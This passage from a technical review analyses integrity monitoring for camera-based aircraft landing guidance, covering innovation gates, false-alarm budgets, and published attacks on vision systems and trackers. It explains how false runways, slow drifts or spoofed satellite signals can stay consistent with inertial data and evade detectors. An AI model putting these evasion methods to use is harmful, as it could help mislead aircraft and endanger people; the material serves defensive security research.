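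These errors matter most far from the runway. They are mainly errors of angle, so a 5-pixel shift represents 3.5 m at 2,000 m but only 0.5 m at 300 m. Uncertainty in the aircraft's position also widens the gate to about 21 pixels at 300 m, so a 5-pixel shift there is unlikely to cause a rejection.

### Gates that widen with measured motion

A gate wide enough for the roughest moment would be unnecessarily wide for the rest of the approach. The filter can instead add a term to the camera's variance that grows with the rotation rate:

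R = R₀ + (f ω δt)²

Here R₀ is the variance in steady flight and δt is now the standard deviation of the timing error. With a poorly synchronised camera (δt = 20 milliseconds), the example gate stays at 6.6 pixels in steady flight and widens to 23 pixels (15 m at 2,000 m) during a turn of 5 degrees per second. Improving the synchronisation preserves more accuracy than widening the gate, because with a δt of 2 milliseconds the same turn would widen the gate by only about a third of a pixel.

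Widening the gate during turbulence lets an attacker pass larger false measurements. If the filter's weighting stays unchanged, a false measurement at the edge of the 23-pixel gate shifts the position estimate by 3.3 m in one frame. If the filter uses the larger variance for both gating and weighting, the same measurement shifts the estimate by only 0.3 m, less than the 1 m shift from a measurement at the edge of the narrow gate. However, true measurements also receive less weight, so the filter relies more on the IMU until the motion stops.

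Gyroscope measurements should control how far the gate widens in turbulence. Some adaptive filters instead estimate the camera's noise from recent innovations, the differences between measured and predicted values, so a run of large innovations widens the gate. An attacker who controls the images could then add noise to the runway's apparent position, wait for the gate to widen and introduce a larger false movement. Capping the gate's width would limit this risk but bring back some false rejections in the worst turbulence.

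### Requiring several failures in a row

The continuity budget applies to alarms rather than to individual rejected frames, so a design can use a tight gate for each frame and raise an alarm only after several consecutive failures.

If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three failures in a row before an alarm would allow a much tighter gate. When a single failure triggers an alarm, testing every frame within the budget of 3 in 100 requires a gate of 4.9 standard deviations. When an alarm takes three failures in a row, each frame can have a 1.9% chance of failing, because the chance of three in a row is 0.019³, or about 7 in a million. The gate then shrinks to 2.8 standard deviations, and the alarm comes only a fifteenth of a second later.

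This calculation underestimates false alarms in turbulence because a gust lasts for many frames, so errors in successive frames are not independent. In the extreme case, the error stays the same for the 0.9 seconds the aircraft takes to cross a gust. If one frame fails, the next two also fail, so the chance of three failures in a row is 1.9%, not 7 in a million. A 150-second approach contains about 170 such periods, which would produce about three false alarms per approach instead of 3 in every 100 approaches. Errors in a real system would fall between this case and full independence. Timing errors follow the aircraft's rotation, so they last about as long as the gusts do, and the network may also repeat its errors on similar images.

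Spacing the tests further apart makes their errors more independent. With one test per second, the three-failure rule is closer to its theoretical performance, but the aircraft flies 140 m in the two seconds between the first failure and the alarm. A designer could also measure how long runs of failures last on recorded approaches and choose the required number of failures from those data, without assuming independence.

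The rule must not delay the rejection of individual frames. If the filter keeps using failed frames until the third failure, an attacker could repeat a pattern of two false frames and one true frame without ever triggering an alarm. Discarding each frame as soon as it fails keeps it out of the position estimate. Counting failures over a longer period, for example ten in the last 30 frames, prevents a single good frame from resetting the count. The taxiing monitor of He and colleagues similarly limits how many brief episodes may occur within 20 seconds.

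### When large errors are common

All these gates assume Gaussian errors, but camera errors often have heavier tails, meaning large errors are more common. Suppose 99% of measurements have the expected standard deviation and 1% have one five times as large, perhaps because of glare or a bird crossing the runway in the image. At a gate of 4.1 standard deviations, the false-alarm rate would rise from 0.02% to 0.7%, and an average approach would have about one false alarm in its 150 tests.

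Widening the gate alone would restore the intended rate only at 14 standard deviations, or 15 m at 2,000 m. A stricter budget barely widens the gate when errors are Gaussian, but with heavy tails it can widen the gate so much that the check is useless. Requiring several failures before raising an alarm works better if the large errors are isolated, though glare that lasts several seconds would still cause an alarm.

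Satellite navigation has a more general method. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, 2025) sets thresholds for detecting faulty satellites without assuming that errors are Gaussian. It divides the false-alarm budget equally among the possible faults, then derives each threshold from the distribution of the test statistic. The same approach could work for a camera if engineers knew how often large errors occur. They would need separate distributions for different distances, weather and lighting, because an average over all conditions would hide the ones that cause most false alarms.

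Zhu and colleagues designed their simulator partly to provide such data. It records the true position of each runway feature, so a developer can calculate the error of every detection and group the errors by airport, weather, distance or obstruction. It can also simulate faults in the camera's calibration or mounting. However, changing the weather alters only the picture, and the aircraft keeps to its prescribed path. To study false rejections, a developer would have to add the motion caused by the wind and the resulting blur and timing errors.

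### The shortage of flight data

Published nuisance-rejection rates from real runway approaches are hard to find, and the available results come from easier conditions. Valentin and colleagues and Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on separate still images, so their results are little help in predicting how a check that compares the camera with an IMU would perform in turbulence.

One obstacle is access to recordings. Zhu and colleagues report that confidentiality limited their access to real approach recordings, especially those with camera and aircraft data. They compared their simulated images with real ones from the LARD data set and approach videos from YouTube. For many of these, the camera's properties and the aircraft's position are unknown. Such images can show whether a simulated scene looks realistic, but calculating an innovation also requires the matching inertial data.

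If a monitor raised no false alarms on 100 independent approaches, engineers could say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was below about 3% per approach, the budget in the design of Thys and colleagues. They would also need about 100 such approaches in rough air, because a low average rate could hide frequent alarms in turbulence. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 fault in 1,000, they would need it to catch all of about 3,000 different faults, which they could insert into the recordings after the flights.

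## Which attacks on the camera do these checks catch?

A plausibility check catches an attack only if the false camera outputs break a rule that real motion follows. Many published attacks break one because their designers aimed to fool a neural network on individual pictures and ignored how the false output would change over time. The experiments below used road vehicles, ground robots and small drones, often in simulation, so the runway figures are calculations for the example aircraft.

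### Sudden onset

An attacker who switches on a projector or starts altering the video partway through an approach replaces a true runway position with a false one between two frames. At 2,000 m, a sideways jump of 20 m falls far outside the gate. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar jump in a driving simulator by changing a car's reported position for ten frames. The displacement measure immediately rose from 4 to 60, well above the alarm threshold of 20. The test falsified the car's position data, not its camera images, but the same check applies to both because no vehicle can move that far in one frame.

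The warning may not last. Xu and colleagues compare positions over a window of ten frames, so if a false position persisted for longer than that, both ends of the comparison would be false and the displacement would look normal again. A gate based on an IMU keeps rejecting the false position for longer, because rejected outputs do not move the estimate. With the better accelerometer and the starting errors assumed earlier, the gate would take about 50 seconds to widen to 20 m while the aircraft navigated on its IMU alone. If the attack began at 2,000 m, the aircraft would reach the runway in 29 seconds, while the gate was still rejecting the false position. If it began at 6,000 m, the false position could pass the gate before landing.

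### Effects that come and go

Xu and colleagues describe another sign of attack, "target flickering", in which the false output appears, vanishes and returns. This happens because patterns that fool a network are often more sensitive to distance and viewing angle than real objects are.

A small pattern on the ground could hardly affect the network until late in the approach, when its effect would appear to start suddenly. From 6,000 m, a 3 m square pattern beside the threshold would be 1.5 pixels wide in the example camera, but less than a tenth of a pixel tall because the viewing angle is so shallow. At 300 m, it would be 30 pixels wide and 3 pixels tall.

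The PhyScout detector follows distinctive points in the scene from frame to frame. It raises an alarm if an object drops out of the detections while the points on it stay where they should be. Xu and colleagues tried it on a small ground robot that drove towards printed stop signs from 5 m away at 1 m/s. Some of the signs carried a pattern meant to hide them from the detection network. PhyScout flagged all of these, at three viewing angles, and none of the ordinary signs. However, even 20 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. A rule that flags vanishing detections would also have to tolerate the ordinary gaps in runway detection during an approach.

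Trackers bridge short gaps, so very brief attacks have no effect. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, therefore raise an alarm only when a suspicious result outlasts the tracker's memory. They also warn that strong, lasting attacks still get through a tracker.

Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, confirmed this in a driving simulator with four common trackers. They added faint noise to the images, which filled the detector's output with false objects. A standard tracking score out of 100 fell from 53–56 to 15–17 with one detector and to 25–27 with a newer one. These trackers use a Kalman filter to predict where each object will appear, but the predictions are based on earlier detections by the same network, so they provide no independent evidence that the objects are real.

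### False runways that grow at the wrong rate

Suppose an attacker marks out a half-size runway, 22.5 m wide. From 1,000 m, it looks as wide as the real runway does from 2,000 m, so the software reports a distance of 2,000 m. But the false runway widens in the image by 4.7 pixels per second instead of 2.4, which implies a closing speed of 140 m/s, well above the highest plausible ground speed of 85 m/s. If errors in successive frames were independent, a monitor could detect the difference within a second or two.

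Xu and colleagues use the same principle to detect phantom obstacles. Their software assigns the obstacle's claimed distance to the visible points inside its box, predicts where those points should appear in the next picture, and compares the prediction with that picture. In the simulator, they inserted a phantom obstacle where the camera saw only distant kerbs. The kerbs did not move across the picture as nearby points would, so the prediction error crossed the alarm threshold as soon as the attack began.

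A full-size false runway on the ground would pass this test, because its image would grow at the correct rate.

### Images that disagree with the other sensors

If the false runway moves smoothly and grows as a real one would, only other sensors can reveal it. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, measured how much those sensors help detect such attacks.

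The simulation used a four-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera. In one task the drone followed a moving ground vehicle, and in the other it landed on the vehicle. The vehicle carried a square marker of known size, so the marker's size and place in the image gave the drone's relative position. An IMU and a satellite receiver measured the drone's motion. One attack detector applied a chi-square test to the Kalman filter's innovations, and the other was a neural network that examined sequences of measurements. Both had a false-alarm rate of 1%.

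In one set of tests, the attacker falsified only the images. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm.

| Task | Deviation | Chi-square test | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 1% | 5% |
| A | 0.4 m | 79% | 42% |
| A | 0.6 m or more | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.1 m | 17% | 17% |
| B | 0.3 m | 49% | 49% |
| B | 0.5 m | 81% | 67% |

The paper's captions identify task A as landing and task B as following, but its text reverses them. Whichever is correct, both detectors caught most image-only attacks once the deviation reached about half a metre.

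In the other set, the attacker also falsified the IMU and satellite data. The false position followed a model of the drone's flight dynamics, and the attacker made every sensor agree with that position. Each attack began with a small false change in the drone's state, which then grew. The next table gives the alarm rates for three sizes of starting change, with the chi-square test first and the neural network second.

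| Starting change | Following | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9%, 1.1% | 1%, 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.9%, 1.4% | 1.1%, 1% |
| 0.1 | 26%, 55% | 55%, 79% |

With the two smaller starting changes, the detectors raised alarms about as often as they did without an attack. The largest was easier to detect because it caused a jump in the first false measurements. A smaller starting change hides the attack better but takes longer to have an effect. In the main trials, the starting change was a false roll angle of 0.01, or about 0.6 degrees if the unit is radians. The drone ended 3 m off course when following and 1 m off when landing, at which point the vehicle left the camera's view.

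In task A, a false position of 0.6 m in the images triggered an alarm every time because it conflicted with sensors that still measured the true flight. When the attack also falsified those sensors' readings to match the images, the detectors had no conflict to detect. A landing system's defence against false images therefore depends on having at least one motion sensor that the attacker cannot manipulate.

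An IMU is a good candidate for checking the camera's output because an attacker cannot falsify its readings with counterfeit satellite signals. Khazraei and colleagues falsified both kinds of sensor together, so their results don't show how well an untouched IMU would help detect an attack that combines false images with false satellite positions.

### From a drone and a marker to a runway

The distances in the drone experiment do not apply to a landing approach. For the example aircraft at 2,000 m, a deviation of 0.4 m moves the runway by 0.6 pixels, which is less than the camera's noise. The gate there extends about 4.4 m to each side. A 1 m error can make a drone miss its marker, but it matters much less on a runway 45 m wide.

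The false-alarm rate was also far too high for an airliner. At one test per second, a 1% rate would cause an average of 1.5 false alarms per approach. Thys and colleagues allow only 2 false alarms per 10,000 tests. If the errors were Gaussian, a chi-square test with that limit would detect the 0.4 m deviation in task A about 40% of the time instead of 79%.

A runway is easier to check than the marker in one respect, because it does not move. But the drone had satellite positions throughout, whereas a landing system may need its camera because satellite navigation has failed.

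The simulation also left out many of the conditions that make a gate wide in practice. Its images showed a high-contrast marker designed for easy detection, whereas glare, worn paint and haze make a real runway harder to detect.

### Detectors built for road driving

Researchers have tested more detectors of this kind on roads than on aircraft. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, which looks for mislabeled objects. A neural network classifies each object by how its bounding box moves and changes shape. If the camera software labels an object a person but its box moves like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs only about five frames. In road trials with misleading patterns shown on a screen or by a projector, it caught 43 of 45 attacks.

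An attack on a landing camera would change where the runway appears but not its label, so PercepGuard itself would be of little use. Its results with extra sensors are more relevant. Man and colleagues added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, and tested the detector in a simulator against attackers who knew how it worked. It caught 99% of attacks that altered only the camera images, 85% when the attacker also falsified the car's speed, and 73% when the attacker falsified both speeds. As in the drone experiment, the extra measurements helped most when the attacker could not change them.

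AdvIT, by Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), checks whether frames are consistent using optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture has moved since earlier frames. Faint noise added to fool a network tends to break this consistency. Xiao and colleagues report that detection rates stayed almost the same against attackers with access to the detector, and that each check took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. The example aircraft would fly 2 to 28 m in that time. The tests covered only noise too faint for people to notice. Man and colleagues point out that a visible printed patch can escape detection by keeping the flow consistent across many frames. A marking painted beside a runway would also keep the flow consistent.

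VisionGuard, by Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), checks the vehicle's movement for signs of an attack. An intermittent false detection makes the vehicle brake or swerve abruptly, so its speed departs from the predicted pattern. According to the code record for *VisionGuard*, the developers evaluated nine attacks in simulation and in physical trials. On an approach, such a check would react only after the autopilot had begun to follow the false runway, and it might miss a false runway that drifted smoothly, because the steering would also be smooth.

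Other designs combine more evidence. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) models the objects in a scene and their relationships over time, and reports that the method resists attackers who adapt to it. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier on successive images from three cameras with overlapping views. A second camera could help an aircraft in the same way, unless the attacker could alter both images consistently.

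### Attackers who know the detector

Detection rates often fall sharply when someone other than the developers designs the attack. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on drones that follow a person. The attack used a printed umbrella that made the person seem further away. One detector, VOGUES, checks whether a tracked person's body and posture change naturally.

| Detector and test | False alarms | Attack ignores the detector | Attack adapts to the detector |
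|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, driving videos | 5% | 99.6–100% | 86–99% |
| PercepGuard, drones | 0.7% | 61% | 3% |
| VOGUES, drones | 4% | 89% | 52% |

VOGUES also raised an alarm in 66% of cases when the person opened an ordinary umbrella, so its 52% alarm rate on the adapted attack does not show that it could recognise that attack. VisionGuard missed the attack at every alarm threshold that Xie and colleagues tried, including some at which normal flight set off the alarm. That comparison used only one simulated flight of each kind.

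The version of PercepGuard in the drone test failed because it used only the person's bounding box, without the drone's speed. A person can walk away, so a box that shrinks smoothly is plausible. This weakness would matter less on an approach because runways don't move, so a shrinking runway would contradict the measured speed of an aircraft flying towards it.

PercepGuard scored lower in another independent test than its developers' results suggest. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) used 147 attacked driving sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

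Xu and colleagues considered attackers who understand PhyScout, but measured only how hard it is for them to cause false alarms. An attacker had to move more than 62% of the tracked points in a picture to disturb the result, and small patches had little effect. The tests do not show how easily an attacker could give a false position while keeping the error low, which is the greater danger in a landing.

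Even false-alarm rates that seem low for road vehicles are high for aviation. At 5% per test, 150 independent tests during an approach would produce an average of 7.5 false alarms.

### Runway images

None of these attack experiments used images from a runway approach. Dario and colleagues and Valentin and colleagues did test on runway images, but they used separate still images and included no attacks, so they did not measure how often a temporal check detects an attack.

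Developers could measure that rate by inserting false runway positions into recorded approaches. They would need to include attacks that begin gradually and stay inside the gate, because almost any temporal check would look effective in a test with only sudden jumps.

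## Why do attacks that stay consistent with flight dynamics pass?

Plausibility checks test how the camera output changes, so they miss an error that changes as a real motion would, or that never changes. If two aircraft fly side by side, 30 m apart, and make identical manoeuvres, the gyroscopes and accelerometers in their IMUs give identical readings, because they do not measure position. The readings still match if one aircraft drifts away from the other at a steady 0.3 m/s. If the IMU is aboard one aircraft and a false camera output shows the other's flight, the camera and the IMU agree in every frame.

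In symbols, the IMU cannot contradict a false sideways offset of the form

e(t) = e₀ + v₀t

because a constant offset e₀ and a constant drift speed v₀ involve no acceleration. Only the filter's earlier estimates of position and velocity can conflict with it. How far such an attack can go therefore depends on how accurate those estimates were when it began.

### A false runway fixed to the ground

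Suppose markings 30 m to the right of the real runway make the software detect a runway there. An aircraft that followed them to touchdown would land 7.5 m beyond the real runway's edge. In the example camera, the false runway appears 15 pixels to the right of the real one from 6,000 m, 45 pixels from 2,000 m and 300 pixels from 300 m. A real runway there would move through the image in the same way, so the false one passes every test of how a fixed, flat surface should appear to move.

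Only the first detection of the false runway can produce a jump. If the software has been tracking the real runway and switches to the false one at 2,000 m, the 45-pixel jump falls far outside the gate of 4.1 standard deviations, or 6.6 pixels. If the software finds the false runway first, at 6,000 m, the innovation is only 15 pixels. With the same 4.1-standard-deviation gate and the camera and orientation errors assumed earlier, the filter would reject the false runway only if the uncertainty in its sideways position estimate was below about 6.7 m. After a minute of navigating on the IMU alone, that uncertainty is about 7 m, just enough for the false runway to pass.

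Once the filter accepts the false runway, the autopilot steers towards it. If the correction takes 40 seconds, the aircraft banks by less than half a degree each way and its sideways speed peaks at 1.5 m/s, about the 3-knot limit. The IMU records the turn, and the false runway moves towards the centre of the image as the filter predicts. With each frame, the filter's calculated uncertainty decreases, even though its estimated position is 30 m off.

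A printed pattern that disturbs a neural network would be harder to keep consistent than a false marking, because its effect depends on how the network responds at each distance. To keep the position error at 30 m as the distance falls from 6,000 m to 300 m, the pattern would have to shift the runway corners in the image twenty times as far by the end as at the start.

*Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) found that a single texture could keep disturbing networks in videos and along camera paths not used to design it. The effect persisted when the researchers printed the texture and filmed it. This suggests that a fixed pattern can have a lasting effect. But the networks interpreted events in videos and predicted what would happen next, so the results don't suggest that a fixed pattern can produce a steady position error.

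### Drift that looks like sensor error

An attacker who controls the image data can make the false position drift slowly. The filter allows for small errors in its own estimates of velocity, tilt and accelerometer bias and uses the camera to correct them, so a slow drift can look like one of these corrections.

With the better accelerometer and the starting errors assumed earlier, the velocity error would account for 8 m of sideways movement over the 82-second approach, the tilt error for 6 m and the accelerometer bias for 1.6 m. The root sum square of the three is about 10 m, nearly half the distance from the centre line to the runway's edge. An accelerometer bias of 1 milli-g would account for 33 m by itself.

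These are one-standard-deviation figures, so the filter has to treat movements of this size as normal. Larger ones can also escape. If the filter's errors are Gaussian and correctly modelled, a steady false drift v₀ raises the expected sum of q, the squared normalised innovation, by at most

(v₀ / σᵥ)²

where σᵥ is the uncertainty in the starting velocity. This limit applies however many frames the test adds up. With σᵥ = 0.1 m/s, a drift of 0.3 m/s adds at most 9 to the sum. Over the whole approach, the sum for four corners is normally about 20,000 and varies at random by about 200, so a test of the sum would not notice the drift.

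A test designed for steady drift would do better. The table gives the highest detection rate any test could achieve if it raised a false alarm on 3 approaches in 100. It assumes the test compares only the camera and the IMU, and that the designer knew the drift's speed and direction in advance.

| False sideways drift | Error after 82 seconds | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 4 m | 8% |
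| 0.1 m/s | 8 m | 19% |
| 0.2 m/s | 16 m | 55% |
| 0.3 m/s | 25 m | 87% |

The drift in the last row would take the aircraft past the edge of the runway. Real detection rates would be lower, because camera noise hides part of the drift and the filter can attribute another part to tilt or bias. The IMU is still very useful, since a fixed sideways speed limit of 3 knots would allow a false movement of more than 120 m in the same time. A drift that begins later must also be smaller to avoid detection, because by then the filter has used correct images to improve its velocity estimate.

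### An error that was there from the start

If the error is present before the check begins, the check has no earlier correct measurement to compare it with. This can happen if the software locks on to a parallel runway, if someone has altered the images from the first frame onward, or if a counterfeit satellite signal sets the filter's starting position. A filter that takes its starting position from the camera will match the camera's output even if that output is wrong.

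A false starting position can make a correct sensor look faulty. Suppose the filter starts at 6,000 m with a position that is 30 m wrong and a calculated uncertainty of 2 m. If a correct satellite position with an uncertainty of 3 m arrives next, the two positions differ by about eight standard deviations, so the filter rejects the satellite position and keeps the false one. If the satellite position had arrived first, the filter would have rejected the camera's position instead.

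Restarting the filter during the approach creates the same problem. If the system loses the runway and takes a new starting position from the next detection, a false runway no longer has to pass the gate.

### When no detector can succeed

Control theory has a general version of this argument. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, studied a linear system with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter, an automatic controller and a failure detector. They derived a necessary and sufficient condition under which an attacker who falsifies readings from some of the sensors can destabilise the system without triggering the detector. According to Mo's web page for the paper, one of its proofs was wrong but the theorem is correct.

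Khazraei and Pajic (2020) restate the condition in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*. The system must be unstable, meaning that a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it, and the falsified sensors must register this deviation. Any untouched sensor that also registered it would increasingly disagree with the false data.

When the condition holds, the error can grow without limit. The approach in the example lasts only 82 seconds, so it is more useful to know how far the error can grow before touchdown. *Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* shows how to calculate an outer limit on how far an attacker can push a system and its position estimate without triggering a chi-square detector.

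These results concern particular detectors. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) defined stealth without assuming which test the defender uses. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, extended this approach to systems that steer by camera. In their analysis, the false data show the system in a state that differs from the true one by s. For a linear system, this difference changes from one time step to the next as

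sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ

where the matrix A describes how the system moves when nobody steers it. Two real flights with the same control inputs would differ in the same way, as in the example of the two aircraft.

Khazraei and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's chance of catching it exceeds that detector's false-alarm rate by more than ε. They prove that an attack is ε-stealthy if

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1 / (1 − ε²))

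P is the distribution of the sensor data in normal operation, and Q is the distribution under attack. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the divergence over the whole attack is 0.01, ε is about 0.1. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate could catch the attack at most 11% of the time, even if it used a neural network or examined the entire recording.

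The proof that such attacks exist depends on several assumptions:

- **Control:** The attacker can replace the images and, if necessary, the readings of other sensors.
- **Knowledge:** The attacker knows how the system moves. If the motion is strongly nonlinear, hiding the attack well also requires an accurate estimate of the system's true state. The attacker does not need to know the vision network or the statistics of the sensor noise.
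- **Dynamics:** Small deviations grow without control, and the controller normally brings the system back to its intended path.

A good controller helps hide the attack because it makes the falsified data settle quickly into a normal pattern. Khazraei and colleagues also note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that does not meet them may still be vulnerable.

Their simulation of a car is the closest to a runway approach. The car drove at 25 m/s and used a camera to stay in its lane, while another sensor measured its heading. The attack began with a false heading of 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees), a tenth of the heading sensor's typical error. At that speed, the false heading produces a sideways drift of 2.5 cm per second, or 0.75 m in half a minute. One detector used a chi-square test and another added up small deviations over time. In 1,000 runs, neither raised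 alarms more often during the attack than before it.

At the example aircraft's speed, the same false heading would correspond to a drift of 7 cm per second, or almost 6 m over the approach. Under the assumptions of the drift table, no test could detect this drift more than about 12% of the time. But 6 m matters much less on a runway 45 m wide than 0.75 m does in a traffic lane.

### Could an attacker on the ground do this?

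Khazraei and colleagues write that physical interference may not be able to produce the images their attack needs. The attacker would have to alter the images digitally, for example through the camera's firmware or its data connection. Someone using paint or lamps beside the runway does not have that control over the images, and could not easily produce a false drift that matched the aircraft's flight.

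A false runway fixed to the ground creates a constant position offset, which satisfies the equation for s without any adjustment. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the aircraft's speed, weight or controls. However, the offset cannot start small and grow. A 30 m error is fully present at the first detection, so an accurate position estimate at that moment would expose it.

The attacker also does not have to tamper with the IMU, because a constant offset does not affect its readings. But a satellite receiver would still measure the aircraft's true position. In the simulated drone landing, the attack stayed hidden as the error grew because it also falsified the satellite positions.

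### Experiments with attacks on trackers

Researchers have also attacked trackers, the software that follows objects from frame to frame. A tracker is supposed to filter out brief detection errors, but its predictions can prolong them.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated on driving videos that an attack can mislead a tracker by slightly shifting an object's detected position. The shift gave the track a false velocity, so the tracker moved the track away from the object's true position, even after the detections had returned to normal. An attack that only hides the object from the detector must succeed for two seconds without a break, because a typical tracker running at 30 frames per second keeps a track for 60 frames without a matching detection.

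In a test on 20 video clips, the attack succeeded nearly every time when it altered three consecutive frames, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. The trackers estimated each object's velocity from the images alone. A landing filter with an IMU also has a separate measurement of the aircraft's motion, so a few false frames should affect its velocity estimate much less.

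Newer trackers use neural networks that carry a learned memory from one frame to the next. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tested five such trackers on standard tracking videos and found that the memory helped an attack's effects persist. The attacks lowered a tracking score out of 100 by up to about 30 points. The memory doesn't provide independent evidence, because false images can corrupt it too.

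Other attacks produce obviously unnatural motion. The attack in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) made a drone's tracker jump between parts of the background and oscillate. A temporal check should catch such movement easily.

Xie and colleagues designed FlyTrap, the printed umbrella that makes a drone fly too close to the person it is following, to avoid this weakness. They made the person appear to shrink gradually, as if walking away, and kept the detected outline human-shaped. PercepGuard almost never raised an alarm against this adapted attack.

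Adapting the attack did little to weaken it. Xie and colleagues scored each attack by its average success rate across criteria ranging from lenient to strict. Against one tracker, the score fell from 79% to 77% when they adapted the attack to PercepGuard, and to 69% when they adapted it to VOGUES. Against another tracker, both adaptations raised the score.

These tests assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker. In outdoor tests against such trackers, a person carried the drone forward by hand. Xie and colleagues then tried the umbrellas on three commercial drones whose software they did not know, flying each drone ten times. Only one umbrella design worked, causing crashes in 60% and 80% of flights with the two lightest models and none with the third. Those flights did not include the adaptations against PercepGuard and VOGUES, so they do not show that an attack can both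 control a real drone and evade a consistency detector.

The shrinking would not work against a landing system, because a runway cannot move away. The more relevant finding for landing is that an attacker who knows a check's limits may be able to stay within them with little effort.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also aimed for consistency with *AdvSerial*, a clothing pattern that hides pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a road. They optimised the pattern to cause long, unbroken runs of missed detections. In physical tests, it reduced the detector's average confidence from 84% to 39%. It also remained effective against a system that combines several frames. A similar pattern on an airfield might stop the software from finding the runway, but that would interrupt the guidance rather than send the aircraft to the wrong place.

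### What would reveal these errors

An independent measurement of absolute position could reveal a fixed false runway, a slow drift or an error present from the start, but only if it is accurate enough to separate a dangerous error from noise. With the same gate and a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000, detecting a 30 m offset requires the combined uncertainty of the camera and the independent position to be at most 4.2 m. The limit falls to 3.2 m for a 22.5 m offset, which would put the aircraft over the runway's edge.

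For a false runway, the comparison should happen at the first detection, before the aircraft turns towards the runway. The position could come from satellites or from the radio beams of an instrument landing system. A radio altimeter would help little on flat ground, because it would measure the same height 30 m to the side. If the attacker has altered only the runway markings, the mapped positions of taxiways and buildings in the same image could also expose the error. They would not help if the attacker had shifted the whole image.

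Drift calls for repeated comparisons, but they need not be frequent. Khazraei and Pajic proved that occasional authenticated readings from some of the sensors are enough to keep the error bounded in a different kind of estimator, where the noise has a fixed maximum. In the example, a trusted position every ten seconds would limit a drift of 0.3 m/s to 3 m between comparisons, plus the error in the trusted position. Authentication uses cryptography to show that nobody altered the data on the way from the sensor. It cannot detect a false runway painted on the ground, because the camera's picture of it is genuine.

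A more accurate starting velocity would also leave less room for drift. If its uncertainty fell from 0.1 m/s to 0.02 m/s, a drift of three standard deviations would move the aircraft 5 m during the approach instead of 25 m.

An independent position can reveal an error present from the start only if it comes from a different source than the one that set the filter's starting point. The system should also compare the positions outside the filter, because the filter's gate may otherwise discard the correct one.

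If the camera is replacing failed satellite navigation, the only position estimate independent of the camera may be the last good satellite position, carried forward by the IMU. With the inertial errors assumed earlier, that estimate's uncertainty would reach 4.2 m after about 40 seconds, roughly half the time the example aircraft takes to fly the approach.

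## Does the aircraft's own motion make a consistent attack harder?

The aircraft's motion makes a consistent attack harder if the attacker has to reproduce it. Gusts and autopilot corrections move an aircraft in ways nobody can predict exactly, and the IMU records each movement. False images that omit a movement or show it late don't match the IMU data. But any picture taken by the real camera already contains the movement, so comparing images with IMU data rarely exposes painted markings or altered versions of the real video.

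Most of the evidence comes from research on counterfeit satellite signals, where the attacker always has to supply the motion.

### Why a satellite spoofer has to follow the aircraft

A satellite receiver calculates the position of its own antenna. To pull that position away gradually, a spoofer has to start with signals that match the antenna's true position, then add a small, growing error. The result is

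false position = true position + tracking error + deliberate error

The tracking error is the difference between the aircraft's actual position and the spoofer's estimate of it. If the spoofer assumes a straight descent, every gust that pushes the aircraft off that line adds to the error.

A group at the Illinois Institute of Technology studied this effect between 2015 and 2018. *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers*, by Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, summarises the early results. The group calculated an aircraft's statistical response to vertical gusts instead of simulating about a billion separate approaches. Gusts helped to reveal the attack because the IMU measured the aircraft's response to them, but the false signal did not contain that response.

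The autopilot's reaction to the attack has the same effect, even in still air. Suppose a counterfeit signal shows the aircraft 5 m above the correct path. The autopilot lowers the aircraft to correct the apparent error, and the IMU measures the descent. To stay consistent with that measurement, the false position must fall by the same amount at the same time. If the spoofer keeps broadcasting a position 5 m above the planned path, the disagreement with the IMU grows as the aircraft descends.

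### A summed test against the worst possible attack

A spoofer could avoid these mistakes by tracking the aircraft from the ground, for example with a laser. *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the IMU could still reveal the attack. Its monitor sums the squared normalised innovations over the whole test.

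They then derived the attack that this monitor is least able to detect. Each false measurement affects both the altitude error and the later innovations, so the spoofer wants a sequence that produces as much error as possible for each unit of evidence. In symbols, it maximises

ρ² = (average altitude error)² / λ²

where λ² is the amount the attack adds to the expected sum of q. The best sequence starts with tiny errors and increases them gradually. The early errors corrupt the filter's estimates of velocity and sensor bias, which makes the later ones look normal. A separate search finds the most dangerous overall size for the attack. The calculation assumes that the spoofer knows the exact error statistics of the aircraft's sensors.

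The simulated aircraft was a Boeing 747 on final approach at about 67 m/s, with an autopilot controlling its height. Its accelerometers had a bias of 0.01 milli-g, a fifth of the bias of the better accelerometer in the drift table. The satellite receiver took two measurements per second, and the allowed false-alarm probability was 1 in a million. The risk in the table is the probability that the altitude error exceeds 10 m without an alarm.

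| Spoofer's knowledge of position | Length of attack | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, without delay | Under 135 s | Below 1 in 10 million |
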